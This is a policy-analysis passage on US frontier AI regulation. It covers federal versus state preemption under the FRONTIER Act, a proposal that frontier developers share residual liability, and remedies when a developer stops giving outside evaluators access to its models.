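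The FRONTIER Act as introduced would set something close to a ceiling on state regulation, because states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, and protect children. The June draft had a broader ban on state rules for how companies build models, but it would have expired after three years, the limit mentioned in the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

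Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a December 1 panel that inconsistent requirements burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. This complaint is reasonable for the many state laws that apply to ordinary businesses, but it is much weaker for frontier safety laws, whose heaviest duties fall on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

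The association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about the cost of a few laws aimed at frontier developers.

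At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The advocacy groups whose September letter ARI published asked for a federal floor and wanted the government, not the companies, to set safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would do this only in part, because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

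One advantage of a floor, which neither side emphasises, is that a state with its own law could still demand the same information if the federal office that receives incident reports came under political pressure. Under a ceiling, everyone would depend on that one office, whose head the Secretary of Commerce appoints. The FRONTIER Act partly offsets this risk by letting state attorneys general receive the reports and enforce the penalties.

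The midterm elections of November 2026 strengthened supporters of a federal floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan released an outline of a reworked FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan had not released the full text.

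Under the new version, it may be difficult to decide what "more protective" means. A state might require reports within 24 hours but exempt internal use, while the federal law allows 15 days and covers internal use. Courts could compare the laws one duty at a time, which would keep both the state's 24-hour deadline and the federal coverage of internal use. Comparing the laws as a whole would be simpler for companies, but judges would have to decide whether the shorter deadline outweighs the exemption.

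Democrats also lack the votes to pass a law on their own. They have 56 senators, but need 60 to end a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote, and 67 to override a veto if every senator votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance for light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns. None of the December panellists was confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year.

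Meanwhile, the administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly displace conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, answers that neither a president nor the commission can erase a state statute. An executive order cannot do so by itself, but an agency can sometimes displace state law if Congress has given it the power. The group denies that Congress has given the commission that power here. Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) that the midterms did not cancel any of these measures.

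Political pressure can be enough to stop a state bill from passing. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. A federal floor would not prevent this, because it protects only laws that states have already passed.

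### Shared residual liability

Ordinary liability is limited in a catastrophe because a company cannot pay more than it has. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this the judgment-proof problem and proposes that the other frontier developers cover whatever the responsible one cannot pay. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

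Suppose a developer causes $100 billion in damage and can pay only $40 billion. Four other developers would share the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their risk scores. If those scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $24 billion, $18 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion.

This gives them a reason to watch A before any accident happens. If the accident has a 1% chance each year, the four together face an expected cost of $600 million a year, so persuading A to halve the risk would save them $300 million a year. They could share safety tools, demand outside audits, or set up a mutual insurance fund with lower premiums for careful members. Friedman suggests explicitly exempting such agreements from antitrust law.

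Free-riding remains a problem. If a joint inspection programme cost $150 million a year and halved the risk, even the developer with the largest share would save only $120 million and would not pay for it alone. All four developers would gain by splitting the cost in proportion to their shares, so an industry body might fund the programme even though it had failed to fund tests that mainly protected the public.

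Sharing the damage could also make A less careful if the others started paying before A ran out of money. In the example, they pay only after A has nothing left, so A's own expected cost is $400 million a year with or without the scheme. If they started paying once A had lost $20 billion, A's expected cost would fall to $200 million. Friedman therefore thinks requiring A to exhaust its own money first is the cleanest design. But he allows for exceptions, since bankrupting a developer might interrupt valuable safety work or let a more reckless company buy its assets.

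Friedman suggests setting each company's share according to its riskiness, approximated from its computing power, model size and revenue. These figures are easy to check, but they mostly measure size, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless smaller one. A better formula would include test results, and the scheme would then depend on honest evaluation bodies.

The scheme could also discourage candour after an accident. Rivals would owe money only if a court held A liable, so all of them would benefit if the cause remained unproven. Any such scheme should include a duty to preserve records and independent investigators. As Friedman acknowledges, it also relies on ordinary liability law, so if courts rarely hold AI developers liable, their rivals are unlikely to have to pay.

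### Laws that protect institutions

Most of these laws regulate developers and help shared institutions only as a side effect. For example, SB 53 makes a company publish a framework but does not give METR or any other evaluator a right to see a model. The RAISE Act is similar. Both laws do support incident reporting by requiring developers to send reports to a public body.

Other provisions protect the institution more directly:

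- **Money and a legal basis.** The June draft would have funded the US centre and made it harder to abolish, though not harder to silence.
- **Independence from industry.** The FRONTIER Act would bar conflicted verifiers and make the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, report every year on how independent they are.
- **More than one recipient.** Congressional leaders under Moran's bill, and state attorneys general under the FRONTIER Act, would receive information that a federal agency might prefer to keep to itself.
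- **Limits on officials.** The emergency procedure would require written reasons and end dates for one kind of federal order.

None of these would make the US centre start publishing again. Verifiers' reports might also stay private. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, an automated summary of the bill, lists an exemption that would shield these reports from public records requests. If that is accurate, the public would have to rely on developers' own transparency reports and the redacted annual audits, and only officials would see the most thorough assessments. A short public summary of each assessment, without dangerous details, would serve rival developers and customers much better.

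### When a developer stops giving access

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion used to let a government institute and a private evaluator test every model before release, but now refuses both.

The choice of remedy should depend first on why the developer refused to work with a shared safety institution. If a government asked it to refuse, the remedy should apply to the officials who made the request. If the developer has instead hired an equally skilled and independent evaluator that publishes its findings, the public has lost little and the state should leave the company alone.

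If neither is true, the next step is to check what the developer promised. A developer that tells customers outsiders test its models after that testing has ended is deceiving them, and the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive business practices. If the developer breaks a promise in its SB 53 framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the developer can avoid both by announcing the change and rewriting its framework, so existing law punishes hidden withdrawals more effectively than open ones.

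Europe could go further, because the AI Act lets the European Commission, in some circumstances, evaluate a general-purpose model itself and demand access to do so. This would give officials information about a model on sale in Europe, though not necessarily before release. The institute and the private evaluator would still lack access.

Whether a new duty of access is justified depends on the danger and on who else is testing. In the earlier example, weaker testing adds $30 million to the expected loss per release. If a second evaluator would catch half of what gets through, and developers act on half of the findings, the added loss is $7.5 million, so spending $10 million to restore the tests would be wasteful. If the model could do $50 billion in damage instead of $5 billion, the added loss would be $75 million even with the second evaluator, and compulsory access would be easy to defend.

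For the less dangerous model, the government could pay for other tests that need no special access, such as tests of the released product. It could also refuse to buy models that no outsider has examined. Neither step forces the developer to do anything, but losing government contracts might persuade it to allow an outside examination.

For the more dangerous model, the FRONTIER Act would give a licensed verifier access at any time. A developer that refused would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 60 days would cost it at most $60 million, while it earned about $8.2 billion. If the developer expected the verifier to delay an important launch, it might well choose to pay. A fine set as a share of revenue, as in the European Union, would be more effective.

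The bill would also take time to work. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a new verifier would need more time to learn the developer's systems. Even then, access would go to the verifier, not to the two evaluators that lost it. The British institute would gain nothing unless Congress allowed its tests to count towards compliance.

A stop order should be the last remedy tried. Under the bill, the Secretary would need to find in writing that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk before issuing a final order. Refusing to let outsiders inspect a model is suspicious, but it does not prove that the model presents such a risk. If the verifier did get access and found one, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
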